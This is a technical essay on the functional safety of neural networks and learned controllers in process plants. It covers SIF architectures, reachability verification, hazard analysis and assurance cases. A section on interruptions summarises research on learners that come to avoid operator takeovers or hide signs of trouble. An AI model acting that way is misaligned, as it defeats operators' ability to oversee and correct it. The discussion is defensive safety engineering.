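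For a Class II component, much of the additional work concerns data. The developers of the leak detector would check that their images include every leak scenario from the hazard analysis, with reasonable variations of each, such as weather and time of day. They would also check that they have enough images and that small changes to an image do not change the result. These checks make gaps less likely but do not give a failure probability. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a comment on TR 5469, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how to verify and validate learned subsystems in safety-critical use.

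The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469, is meant to go further. A joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing it in three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the proposal for the guidance part, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and AI as a development tool. Voting and comments on the committee draft of the examples part closed on 11 April 2026, according to its project entry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Experts can still change the content substantially at this early stage.

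### One camera image through the architecture

TR 5469 describes three ways to build a system around a learned component. Designers can add a backup that works without AI, a supervisor that keeps the output within safe limits, or several learned components with a vote between them. One of these can be enough, but designers may also combine them. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024), a presentation to an ISA event, shows how all three would fit into a SIF.

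Suppose that on the vessel three networks, which different teams trained on different images, each estimate the leak rate. The trip limit is still 0.1 kg per second. An image then passes through the SIF as follows:

1. The supervisor, an ordinary program, checks that the image is new, sharp and similar enough to the training images.
2. The networks estimate 0.30, 0.26 and 0.02 kg per second.
3. The voting logic takes the middle value, 0.26.
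4. The limiting logic looks at the fixed gas detector. If it reads more than 20% of the lowest concentration that can burn, the logic raises any estimate below 0.1 to 0.1. The detector reads 5%, so 0.26 passes unchanged.
5. The supervisor has found no problem, so the switch passes on this value instead of the backup's decision. Fixed logic compares 0.26 with the limit and cuts the current to the solenoid, and the inlet valve closes.

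Other images test the remaining parts:

| Situation | Estimates (kg/s) | What the other parts do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak in fog | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00 | The supervisor recognizes the fog and switches to the backup, which trips if the gas detector reads 10% | A trip only if gas reaches the detector |
| Leak of an unfamiliar shape, detector at 25% | 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 | The limiting logic raises the value to 0.1 | A trip |
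| The same leak, with wind blowing the gas away from the detector | 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 | Nothing, because the image looks normal and the detector reads zero | No trip |
| Steam that resembles gas | 0.40, 0.30, 0.00 | The vote passes 0.30 | A false trip |

In the third row, the conventional parts cannot help because only the networks could have found the leak. The plant bought the camera for this case. The architecture protects well against a network's errors where another measurement exists, but much less where there is none.

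A better supervisor would help, but recognizing unfamiliar images is hard. TR 5469 warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving a wrong answer with high confidence, so the supervisor cannot rely on the network's confidence score alone. It also warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that the system merely behaves like the limiter. For example, if the limiting logic accepted a leak estimate only when the gas detector agreed, the system would miss every leak that the gas detector missed.

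Voting helps less when the networks miss the same leaks. Suppose three networks vote by majority and each misses 5% of leaks. If their misses were independent, the vote would miss only 0.7%. But if 2% of leaks are so hard to see that all three networks miss them, and the remaining misses are independent, the vote misses about 2.3%, even though each network still misses 5% overall. TR 5469 recommends using different teams, training data, labelling rules and kinds of sensor. For leaks in fog, only a different kind of sensor is likely to make much difference, such as an acoustic detector, which can pick up the sound of escaping gas.

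The supervisor, the voting and limiting logic, the switch and the backup are part of the SIF, so they have to meet its SIL even though they contain no AI. An error in the switch could disable the trip even if all three networks work correctly.

### The NTNU proposals

Lundteigen expects AI inside a SIF only in rare cases, and argues that these need additional phases in the safety life cycle. Under the proposal in the presentation, a team using AI in the SIS would first decide which tasks the AI performs and how autonomous it is, then analyse the risks it introduces and write a requirements specification for its task. Next, the team would prepare the data, train and validate the AI, and integrate it into the architecture. In service, the plant would monitor the inputs for drift and the outputs for declining performance, and decide when to retrain.

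The separate risk analysis seems the most useful of these additions, because a conventional hazard study of the leak SIF might record only "camera fails". A team that asks how the network could fail would have to consider fog, steam and a change of gas.

Niclas Flehmig, a doctoral researcher at NTNU, extends the architecture of TR 5469 to cover the years after start-up. One component monitors the network's inputs, state and outputs and reports to a supervisor. Another, controlled by the supervisor, retrains and re-verifies the network offline and provides a replacement. Flehmig wants a human supervisor, to build trust in the application.

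Human supervision works for retraining, which can wait a week while someone reads the test results. But if the SIF has only 20 seconds to respond to a leak, a person cannot notice the fog, decide that the network is unreliable and switch to the backup in time. Fixed logic should make that switch, and a person should decide when the network returns to service.

Myklebust and colleagues see more immediate uses for AI in helping the people who look after a SIS, for example by classifying failures from maintenance records. This is less risky than putting AI in the SIF, but it can still cause harm. Suppose an assistant wrongly labels a quarter of the dangerous failures of the vessel's pressure trip as safe. The calculated failure rate falls from 2×10⁻⁶ to 1.5×10⁻⁶ per hour, and the PFDavg from 0.0088 to 0.0066. Lundteigen notes that a plant may lengthen the test interval when the updated PFDavg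 is better than required. If the plant then tests every 18 months, the calculated PFDavg is 0.0099, which is still within SIL 2, but the true value is 0.013, which is SIL 1.

### Detectors that already contain a neural network

Some companies have already put neural networks into safety devices. General Monitors, now part of MSA Safety, developed the FL4000H, a flame detector whose network distinguishes flames from other sources of infrared radiation. The detector ships with the network already trained, so every detector of the same version has the same weights. This makes it an easier case than a controller that each plant trains on its own simulator.

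A SIL certificate for such a detector typically rests on an analysis of how the electronics fail and a review of how the manufacturer develops its products. A separate performance approval shows that the detector responded to standard test fires at stated distances. Neither measures the probability that the network will recognize a fire in a particular plant, so "SIL 2" on the certificate does not mean that the detector misses fewer than one fire in a hundred.

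Experience in the field could supply some of the missing evidence. IEC 61508 allows a manufacturer to base its case partly on an extensive operating history. Lundteigen reports that Exida, a certification company, suggests 30 million hours across at least ten applications, which 1,000 devices would accumulate in 3.4 years. Counting hours works well for electronics, which can fail at any time, but a network can miss a fire only when there is one. If each detector faces a fire once in 100 years, the 1,000 devices will see about 34 fires in those 3.4 years. Even if they detect every fire, the result shows with 95% confidence only that the network misses fewer than about 8% of fires. A software update that changes the weights would also restart the count.

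### When the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act imposes duties on high-risk AI systems, which include two groups of safety components. Annex III defines one group by a list of uses. In the extract shown by Myklebust and colleagues, these include critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and utilities such as gas supply. A learned leak detector that can shut down a gas supply network could therefore be high-risk. Chemical plants and refineries are not on the list.

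They can still fall under the Act through Article 6(1), which covers AI used as a safety component of a product if certain EU product laws apply to the product and require an outside body to assess it. One of these laws is the Pressure Equipment Directive, which covers devices that shut equipment down before it exceeds its pressure limit. If a manufacturer sold such a device for the vessel and used a network in its trip logic, the network could be high-risk even in a chemical plant. It is less clear whether the leak camera could be, because the camera responds to gas outside the vessel and does not limit the pressure.

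In 2022, Sovrano and Masetti expected the Act to open critical infrastructure to AI, and IEC 61508 to be harmonized or replaced by 2024. The 2010 edition is still current in December 2026. Classifying a system as high-risk adds legal duties, such as risk management and monitoring in service, to what the safety standards already require, but it does not make the system acceptable for a SIF.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

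The last two abilities need care in a SIF. Stopping the network leaves the vessel without camera-based leak detection but does not put the vessel in its safe state, so the stop command should either trip the process or switch to the backup. Operators should not be able to cancel a trip halfway through by reversing an output. A manual trip, a controlled reset and a bypass with separate authorization seem a reasonable way to meet the article, because they give people control without weakening the protection.

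As adopted in 2024, the Act set the high-risk rules to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for components of regulated products. The July 2026 amendment began as a proposal to postpone both dates. The dates in the negotiations were 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products, but a company planning a project should confirm them in the consolidated text.

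### Whether to allow learning in a SIF

There is no good case for a learned component in the vessel's high-pressure trip. A transmitter and one comparison are enough, and engineers can test them completely. A network in the trip might also rely on the same simulator as the learned controller that the trip guards against, and so share the simulator's errors. The Japanese guidelines exclude learned components from SIL 2 and above. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, recommends precaution where there is uncertainty and the consequences can be severe. It adds that developers will need alternative safety arguments because AI cannot follow conventional good practice.

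The case for the leak camera is stronger, because leaving it out also carries a risk. Suppose a serious leak occurs once in 20 years and the fixed detectors find 70% of such leaks. The detectors then miss one every 67 years on average. If the camera finds 90% of the leaks they miss, the interval between undetected leaks grows to about 670 years. Even if it finds only half of them, the interval doubles.

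The network can provide this benefit without any authority over the existing protection. Designers can let either the camera or the gas detectors trip the process, with neither able to block the other. If the network misses a leak, the vessel is as well protected as it was without the camera. TR 5469 assigns level C to AI that clearly adds risk reduction and whose failure does not make the risk unacceptable. It suggests changing the design so that components that are hard to test fall into level C.

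False trips are the main drawback. A camera that takes ten images a second produces about 315 million a year, so one false detection per million images would cause around 300 trips a year. The logic could require a leak to appear in 30 successive images, which would take three seconds and filter out brief errors such as a flash of sunlight, but not a false detection caused by a steam plume that lasts for a minute. Weekly false trips would soon tempt operators to bypass the camera.

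The evidence the plant needs depends on how much risk reduction the hazard team claims. If the team claims none, the plant mainly has to show that the camera cannot interfere with other functions and does not trip too often. If the team claims a risk reduction factor of ten, the whole function may fail on one leak in ten, so the network may miss about 9% of leaks. Detecting all of 32 test releases would show this with 95% confidence, if the releases represent the real leaks, including those at night, in fog and beside steam vents. A plant could run 32 releases, but SIL 2 would need about 2,400, which is hardly practical with real gas.

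A network can also contribute without being part of the SIF. TR 5469 mentions that people can sometimes extract knowledge from a trained model and program it as conventional software. If the leak network relies mostly on a cool patch that grows from a flange, engineers could specify, program and test a rule that detects such patches. The rule would probably find fewer leaks than the network, but an assessor could trace every line of its code.

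The network's role can also grow without anyone changing its software. If the camera performs well for a few years, managers may remove some of the fixed gas detectors to save on maintenance. The plant then relies on the camera in place of those detectors, and the hazard team needs evidence for it that wasn't required when it was installed.

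## What it would take to prove that the controller cannot defeat the safety layer

A company that lets a learned controller move valves relies on the trip system to protect the plant whatever the controller does. Failure-free operating hours cannot establish this in a reasonable time, and a safety filter only makes demands on the trip rarer. Engineers can get further by splitting the claim into six premises, because each needs a different kind of evidence:

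1. The controller has no route to the trip logic, its limits or its bypasses.
2. It cannot corrupt what the trip measures.
3. From every state it can bring about, the trip acts in time.
4. Every hazard it can create has a trip, or another adequate layer that the controller cannot affect.
5. It does not lead people to weaken the safety layer.
6. All this stays true after retraining, software updates and changes to the plant.

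If all six premises are true, the trip responds to a demand caused by the controller as reliably as its PFDavg indicates. Proving the premises would therefore show that the controller does not weaken the protection. However, the trip on the main vessel still fails about once in 114 demands, so the hazard team would have to limit how many demands the controller causes.

### No route to the trip logic

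Engineers can list every path by which equipment on the control side could write to the SIS, including network links, engineering workstations, and the reset and bypass commands. They then block each path and test the block, for example by trying to change the 16 bar limit from the controller's own station and account. They don't need to understand the neural network to do this, because if its only output is a number from 0 to 100 that the DCS sends to the outlet valve, no set of weights can turn that number into a command to the logic solver.

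Plants have separated control from safety for decades, so this premise is the best established of the six. But the tests cover only the paths on the list, and the Triton attack showed that intruders can get into a real safety system. The argument also depends on the learned system's output being this narrow, whereas a language-model assistant that can run commands on a workstation has every path that its user account has.

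A controller can defeat the safety layer through the process itself, without using any connection shown on a network drawing. Suppose the start-up override on the vessel's low-pressure trip switches on whenever the pressure is below 5 bar. A controller that opens the outlet too far can then lower the pressure enough to bypass the trip without sending the SIS a message. Engineers should check every automatic bypass for conditions that the controller could create.

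### What the trip measures

Separate transmitters and a rule that keeps SIS readings out of the controller's inputs address the problems of shared equipment and data, but the controller can still change the process in a way that makes a working transmitter give a wrong reading.

Many level transmitters measure the pressure at the bottom of a tank and convert it to a level by assuming a fixed density. Suppose the SIS transmitter on a tank assumes 800 kg/m³, the trip limit is 4.3 m, and the tank overflows at 5.0 m. A learned controller upstream changes the blend, and the density falls to 640 kg/m³. The reading is now 20% too low, so the trip would act at a true level of

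4.3/0.8 = 5.4 m

which the liquid cannot reach, because the tank overflows first. The transmitter has no fault and will pass its next proof test. Similarly, a temperature transmitter in a reactor's outlet pipe follows the reactor temperature only while liquid flows past it.

To establish the premise, engineers would list the conditions under which each SIS measurement is accurate and check whether the controller, acting within its limits, could violate any of them. If it could, they can restrict the controller or choose another type of sensor, such as a radar gauge that measures the distance to the liquid surface.

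This is ordinary instrument engineering, but engineers usually do it for the planned operating range, and training can take the process outside that range. If the reward penalizes a high level reading and the simulator reproduces the transmitter's density error, a lighter blend lowers the reading and so the penalty, and training will favour it. If the simulator supplies the true level, the penalty neither favours nor discourages a lighter blend.

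### Whether the trip is always in time

On the smaller vessel, the trip acts in time if the pressure never rises faster than 0.33 bar per second once it has passed 10 bar. Reachability analysis can prove statements of this kind. It calculates a region that contains every state the process could reach from a given set of starting states within a given time. If that region contains no dangerous state, the process cannot reach one from those starting states within that time.

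The tank from the section on safety filters shows how this works and why it is difficult. The tank has a cross-section of 2 m² and an outflow of 0.5 m³/min. Suppose the level starts somewhere between 3.0 and 3.2 m, and the trained network sets the inflow once a minute to

q = 0.7 − (level − 3.0)

At 3.0 m the inflow is 0.7 m³/min, so the level rises to 3.1 m in the first minute. At 3.2 m the inflow is 0.5 m³/min and the level stays constant. All possible levels are then between 3.1 and 3.2 m, and they keep converging on 3.2 m.

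A real network has no such simple formula, so the software uses bounds. The crudest method takes the lowest and highest inflow anywhere in the range, here 0.5 and 0.7, and applies both to every level. So it combines a level of 3.2 m with an inflow of 0.7, which the network never outputs at that level, and calculates a range of 3.0 to 3.3 m after one minute. After two minutes the range is 2.95 to 3.4 m, and in the sixth minute its upper end passes 4.0 m, although the real level never exceeds 3.2 m.

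The result is then inconclusive. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains that this does not mean the system is unsafe, because the calculated region is deliberately too large. Their program, CLIPPER, can shrink this region in two ways. It can keep track of how later states depend on earlier ones, which would remove the false combination in the tank example. It can also split the range of states into smaller pieces and analyse each one separately.

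The calculation can also run backwards. For the smaller vessel, it would start from pressures above 16 bar and find the states at the trip point that lead to those pressures even when the SIF works. The team would then have to show that the controller cannot bring the vessel into any of those states. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward analysis and reports that this improves performance.

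### The size of systems that the tools can handle

An annual competition gives a good picture of what these tools can do. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. The benchmarks include cars, aircraft, pendulums and a spacecraft, but no process plant. The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the controllers have at most 12 inputs and 6 outputs. The longest period analysed is 40 seconds. The table gives the computing time for a successful proof with three of the tools:

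| Benchmark | State variables | Period | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 5 s | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 58 min | Inconclusive |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Inconclusive | No result | Inconclusive |

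The difficulty of verification depends on the form of the safety limit and how the network was trained, as well as on the number of variables. The docking problem has just four variables, but it remains unsolved because the permitted speed depends nonlinearly on the distance. The two navigation networks do the same job, but the developers trained the second on sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster.

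A proof also applies only to the timing it assumes, so a plant that changes how often its controller runs would need a new one. Three tools verified the single-pendulum controller when it updated its output at fixed intervals. The fourth, immrax, modeled the controller as acting continuously and found that the controller broke the requirement. In tests with discrete time steps, Akinwande and colleagues certified six of the eight problems whose requirements can be met, but none of the tools they compared solved the quadrotor problem.

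The number of control steps matters more than the number of seconds, so forty seconds is less limiting for a chemical plant than it sounds. The quadrotor's controller acts 50 times in its five seconds. A vessel controller that acts every five seconds takes 120 steps in ten minutes, so present tools may be able to handle a small network on a single vessel. They probably can't handle a distillation column, because a model of 50 trays with one temperature and one composition for each has 100 state variables, and the effort tends to grow steeply with each additional variable.

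Faster computers will not remove every obstacle. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) reviews the theory. Even deciding whether a single pass through a common type of network can produce an output in a given region is NP-complete, so the time that every known method needs can grow exponentially with the size of the network. For computations of this kind that run without a time limit, some questions are undecidable, meaning no program can answer them correctly in every case.

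A plant can often avoid analysing the network. If a mechanical stop limits the inlet valve to 40% open, the smaller vessel's trip acts in time whatever the controller commands. This proof takes one line and still holds after any retraining. However, the stop reduces production whenever the process could use a wider opening, and on a unit with many valves, the worst combination of valve positions may create a hazard too fast for any trip to prevent. Analysing the network is most useful in those cases.

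Both kinds of proof are about equations, which may not match the plant. The calculation for the smaller vessel is wrong if the supply pressure is higher than the engineers assumed, or if the real shutoff valve takes 40 seconds to close. Engineers can measure the valve's closing time at each proof test. They can't safely produce the fastest possible pressure rise on a full vessel to check it, so that figure will always depend partly on a model.

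### Finding the hazards: HAZOP and STPA

A trip protects only against a hazard that somebody has identified. In process plants, teams usually identify hazards with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). They go through each pipe and vessel and combine guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure. For "more pressure" in the vessel, the team records "outlet valve closed" as the cause, "vessel bursts" as the consequence and the SIF at 16 bar as the safeguard.

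Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the commands instead. As Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe it, the team defines the accidents to avoid, draws the control loops, identifies unsafe control actions, looks for their causes, and derives safety requirements. There are four kinds of unsafe action. For the command that opens the vessel's outlet valve, they could be:

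| Kind of unsafe action | On the vessel |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | More gas arrives, but the outlet stays at 46% |
| The command itself creates a hazard | The outlet opens while the next unit is already full |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | After a reset, the outlet opens only once the pressure has passed 14 bar |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The outlet stays open until the pressure falls below 5 bar |

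The team then asks why a learned controller might do each of these. The late opening after a reset could happen because the simulator never included a tripped vessel. The team therefore requires the controller to stay off until its input history contains normal operation again.

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that HAZOP and other traditional methods focus mainly on failed components and deviations. Many accidents now, in Leveson's view, involve components that work as intended but interact badly. Software can do what its developers wanted and still be unsafe. Leveson's example is the Shell Moerdijk explosion, where deliberate features of the control software made it harder for operators to control the reaction.

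This argument applies well to several learned controllers on one unit. Suppose one controller lowers its own level by sending more liquid onwards, just as the next controller cuts its inflow to save steam. Both commands are within their limits and no equipment has failed. A HAZOP team may identify the resulting high level, but is less likely to list "both controllers work as trained" as its cause.

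STPA's advantage is smaller on a single vessel, because HAZOP finds the high pressure and its trip just as well. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes HAZOP as easier to conduct and clearer to communicate. Leveson developed STPA, so she is not a neutral judge, and she acknowledges that scientific comparisons with older methods are only beginning. A plant that already has a HAZOP could reasonably keep it and add STPA for the learned controller's commands.

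There is little evidence from process plants. Qi and colleagues reviewed 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with learned components. The systems they list are mostly vehicles, ships, drones and robots, and none is a process plant. Only two of the papers analysed how developers built the system as well as how it operated. This is a serious gap for a learned controller, because its training data or reward may cause a bad command. Qi and colleagues extend STPA to cover development. Such an analysis could catch a reward for saving steam that also applies in standby.

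Engineers can also run the trained controller in the simulator with all the trips switched off and record every limit it breaks. Any such limit without a trip is a gap in the analysis. But the simulator can't reveal a hazard it doesn't model, and neither HAZOP nor STPA can prove that its list of hazards is complete. Some hazards also cause no obvious change for a trip to detect. At Superior, air entered equipment full of hydrocarbons for hours without a sudden change in pressure or temperature.

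### People who weaken the layer

A controller with no access to the SIS can still cause people to disable it. Suppose the controller's abrupt valve moves send brief pressure pulses into the SIS transmitter's sensing line, and four times a year a pulse trips the vessel although the pressure inside is normal. If technicians bypass the SIF for three hours after each trip to check the transmitter, the SIF is bypassed for 12 hours a year, more than the 11 the vessel's risk target allows. Bad advice from the controller, such as a recommendation to bypass a transmitter that is reading correctly, can have the same effect.

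The evidence for this premise comes from records of how people behave. A plant can compare false trips, silenced alarms, overdue proof tests, changed trip limits and hours in bypass before and after the controller enters service. Leveson similarly proposes that a company write down the assumptions its safety depends on and monitor whether each still holds. One such assumption would be that the SIF is in bypass for less than 11 hours a year. General indicators can miss a growing risk. Leveson notes that counting leaks, a common practice, would not have revealed the growing risk before the major process accidents of recent decades.

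Nobody can prove how people will behave years from now. Economic pressure alone can lead people to remove protection. Leveson recalls that it was one reason safety features, including refrigeration, were switched off at the pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984. A controller that works well adds to this pressure, because after four years without a trip the annual test looks like a waste of money. If managers extend the test interval to two years, the vessel's SIF drops to SIL 1. The records can therefore support this premise only for the period they cover.

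### What a learner makes of interruptions

Takeovers can also change the controller's behavior if it learns from them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. Half of the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in. If the robot learns from these interruptions as if they were part of its task, it has a reason to stay indoors. A learned controller could similarly come to avoid whatever makes operators take over. That would be harmless if it avoided high pressures, but not if it avoided only the signs of trouble that operators can see.

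*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that an off switch is technically easy to install, and that the difficulty is training the system so that it does not learn to prevent people from using it. The paper extends the problem to several learners that work together. On a process unit with several learned controllers, for example, overriding one also changes what the others experience.

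Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to act as well as if nobody would interrupt it again. They prove that one standard algorithm, Q-learning, has this property and that another, Sarsa, does not. Both estimate the long-term value Q of each action a in each state s. After every step they move the estimate towards a target:

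Q-learning: r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ·Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, γ discounts later rewards, and s′ is the new state. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in s′, while Sarsa uses the value of the action actually taken there. Suppose r is 1, γ is 0.9, and the best next action is worth 10, but an operator takes over and forces one worth 2. The target for Q-learning is 10, as it would be without the takeover. The target for Sarsa is 2.8, so the takeover lowers the estimated value of the action that came before it. A small modification corrects this by having Sarsa use an action drawn from its own policy during a takeover, instead of the operator's.

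The proofs for these two algorithms rest on strong assumptions:

- There is a finite number of states, and the learner can get from any state to any other.
- The rewards are bounded, and the size of the learning steps shrinks at a suitable rate.
- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- An interruption may at first fail to take effect, and the probability that it works rises to 1 only gradually. Otherwise the learner might not explore enough.

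A real vessel cannot meet these conditions, because it does not return to normal after it bursts and no plant operator would accept a takeover button that sometimes does nothing. A simulator can meet them, at least approximately. The result also covers only interruptions that replace the learner's action, as a takeover does. A trip closes a different valve, so to the learner it is a change in the process. A learner that avoids trips by keeping the pressure low is doing what its designers want, provided it has no other way to avoid them.

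The problem mostly disappears for a controller that is trained on a simulator and then frozen, because takeovers on the plant cannot change its weights. Orseau and Armstrong note that a policy is safely interruptible if its learning is complete before anyone interrupts it. They leave open whether safe interruptibility can be achieved easily for all algorithms, including those that search directly for a policy. They do not analyse FKDPP, the algorithm used at Yokkaichi, but this matters little as long as the model stays frozen.

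When a plant retrains the controller on operating data, leaving out the periods with takeovers is likely to introduce a bias, as Orseau and Armstrong warn. Suppose operators take over whenever a rise to 13.5 bar looks dangerous. If engineers delete those episodes, only the rises that ended well remain, and 13.5 bar looks harmless in the new data. It is better to keep the record up to each takeover and mark what happened next. Deleting trip periods is reasonable for data with a closed inlet, but the minutes before the trip should stay in place.

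### After retraining and other changes

Every piece of evidence so far describes the plant and the controller at one moment. The change procedure therefore has to identify which premises a change could affect:

| Change | What engineers need to check again |
|---|---|
| Retraining with the same inputs, outputs and limits | Hazards, effects on people, and trip timing if its proof used the network |
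| A new input for the network | Dependence on SIS readings, and hazards |
| Control of an additional valve | Routes, measurements, trip timing and hazards |
| A larger valve or a higher supply pressure | Trip timing |
| A DCS software update | Routes to the SIS |
| A new feedstock | Accuracy of the SIS measurements, trip timing and hazards |
| Fewer operators on a shift | Effects on people |

The work needed to re-prove the premises after retraining depends on how engineers first proved them. The proof based on the inlet stop still holds, but a reachability proof for one network does not apply to its successor. The navigation results also show that two networks for the same task can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify, so the tool might no longer reach a conclusion after a controller is retrained.

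Companies already have procedures for planned changes. IET recommends configuration management (keeping control of every version) for the data, AI algorithms and outside software libraries as well as the hardware. Leveson warns that companies too often skip such procedures or apply them loosely. Unplanned changes are harder to manage because nobody submits a change request when catalyst ages, dirt builds up in a valve or the feed gradually becomes heavier. Monitoring the controller's inputs can reveal some of this drift, but it can't reveal that a shutoff valve has become slower, because the controller never measures the valve's speed.

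### The assurance case

An assurance case, or safety case, organizes such evidence into a structured argument. It begins with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. It also lists defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim might be false or the evidence inadequate. Myklebust and colleagues compare the method to arguing in a court of law and suggest it for AI because it can cover safety issues that the standards do not. IET's guidance organizes the case for AI under ten headings, from hazard analysis and data to human factors and maintenance, and recommends considering how these areas interact.

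A case for the smaller vessel might claim that the learned controller cannot defeat the high-pressure trip. In outline:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Defeater | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller has no route to the trip | Failed attempts to write to the SIS from the controller's account | Technicians use one laptop for both systems | Separate laptops, and a key switch that blocks program changes |
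| The trip's pressure reading is correct | Separate nozzle and transmitter, accurate over the permitted range | Both sensing lines could freeze | Heating with an alarm on each line |
| The trip is in time | The 40% inlet stop, and a measured response of 18 seconds | The shutoff valve may slow down with age | Timing at every proof test, and repair above 25 seconds |
| Every hazard has a safeguard | HAZOP, STPA and simulator runs without trips | The team may have missed a mode of operation | The controller stays off in any mode not analysed |
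| People keep the trip in service | Monthly figures for bypasses and false trips | Staff may not record short bypasses | The SIS logs every bypass automatically |
| Changes do not undo the rest | A procedure that lists what to check again | Someone may fit the wrong stop during maintenance | Inspection of the stop before every start-up |

Some replies are stronger than others. A key switch removes most of the doubt about the laptop, but keeping the controller off in unanalysed modes does not help if the team missed a hazard in normal operation. The team should leave that defeater partly open in the safety case and show which other protection, such as the relief valve, limits the consequences.

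The main claim also needs all six smaller claims to be true. If an assessor is 95% confident in each, confidence in all six together can be as low as 70%, or 74% if they are independent. These percentages describe confidence in the argument and are not a PFDavg. Because all six claims must be true, very strong evidence about network separation cannot make up for weak evidence about hazards.

An assurance case can become a paperwork exercise. Leveson cites the inquiry into the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan, which concluded that the assurance work had aimed to show that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for unsafe features. The pressure not to find major problems is also strong when a design is nearly finished. Defeaters (reasons the safety argument might be wrong) help only if someone with no stake in the project writes them while the company can still change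 the design.

### The six premises at Yokkaichi

The column at Yokkaichi has the fullest public record of any learned controller that moves valves in a chemical plant. Here is how that record compares with the six premises:

| Premise | Documented | Not documented | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| No route to the trip | The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and the AI works through the DCS | Which connections could write to the safety system | Partly documented |
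| Correct measurements | The controller's main task is to hold the column's level | Whether the controller and the interlocks share transmitters, and how the blend affects the readings | Not documented |
| Trip in time | People set limits on what the AI could do | Trip response times, and the fastest upset the two valves could cause | Not documented |
| Every hazard has a safeguard | The team checked the model against the Japanese guidelines | The list of hazards and the safeguard for each | Partly documented |
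| No weakening by people | No takeover in the 35-day run, although some operators asked to stop the AI | Bypass hours, false trips and changed limits, before and after | Mostly undocumented |
| Still true after changes | The team refined the model after a scheduled shutdown | What the team checked again afterwards | Partly documented |

The staged introduction that Yokogawa describes, from simulator to direct control, is good evidence that the controller could do its job. So are the earlier tests of the algorithm, which Yokogawa's 2022 announcement says included a control training system in 2019 and a simulation of an entire plant in April 2020. This evidence is less relevant to the premises, most of which concern the trip system and the people around it.

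Plants rarely publish their interlock lists or hazard studies, so the companies may have done the work without making it public. The engineers at Yokkaichi may have had convincing answers to every point in the table, but outsiders cannot check them. Four years of successful operation therefore do not yet give another plant an argument it can reuse.

The companies could easily publish some of the missing evidence without revealing much about the process. They could give the number of trips and bypass hours for each year since 2020, compare the response time of each relevant interlock with the time available, and state whether the controller shares any transmitter or valve with those interlocks. The most useful additional evidence for Yokogawa's claim that the same model could stay in use after plant modifications would be a list of the modifications and the safety checks that engineers repeated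 after each one.
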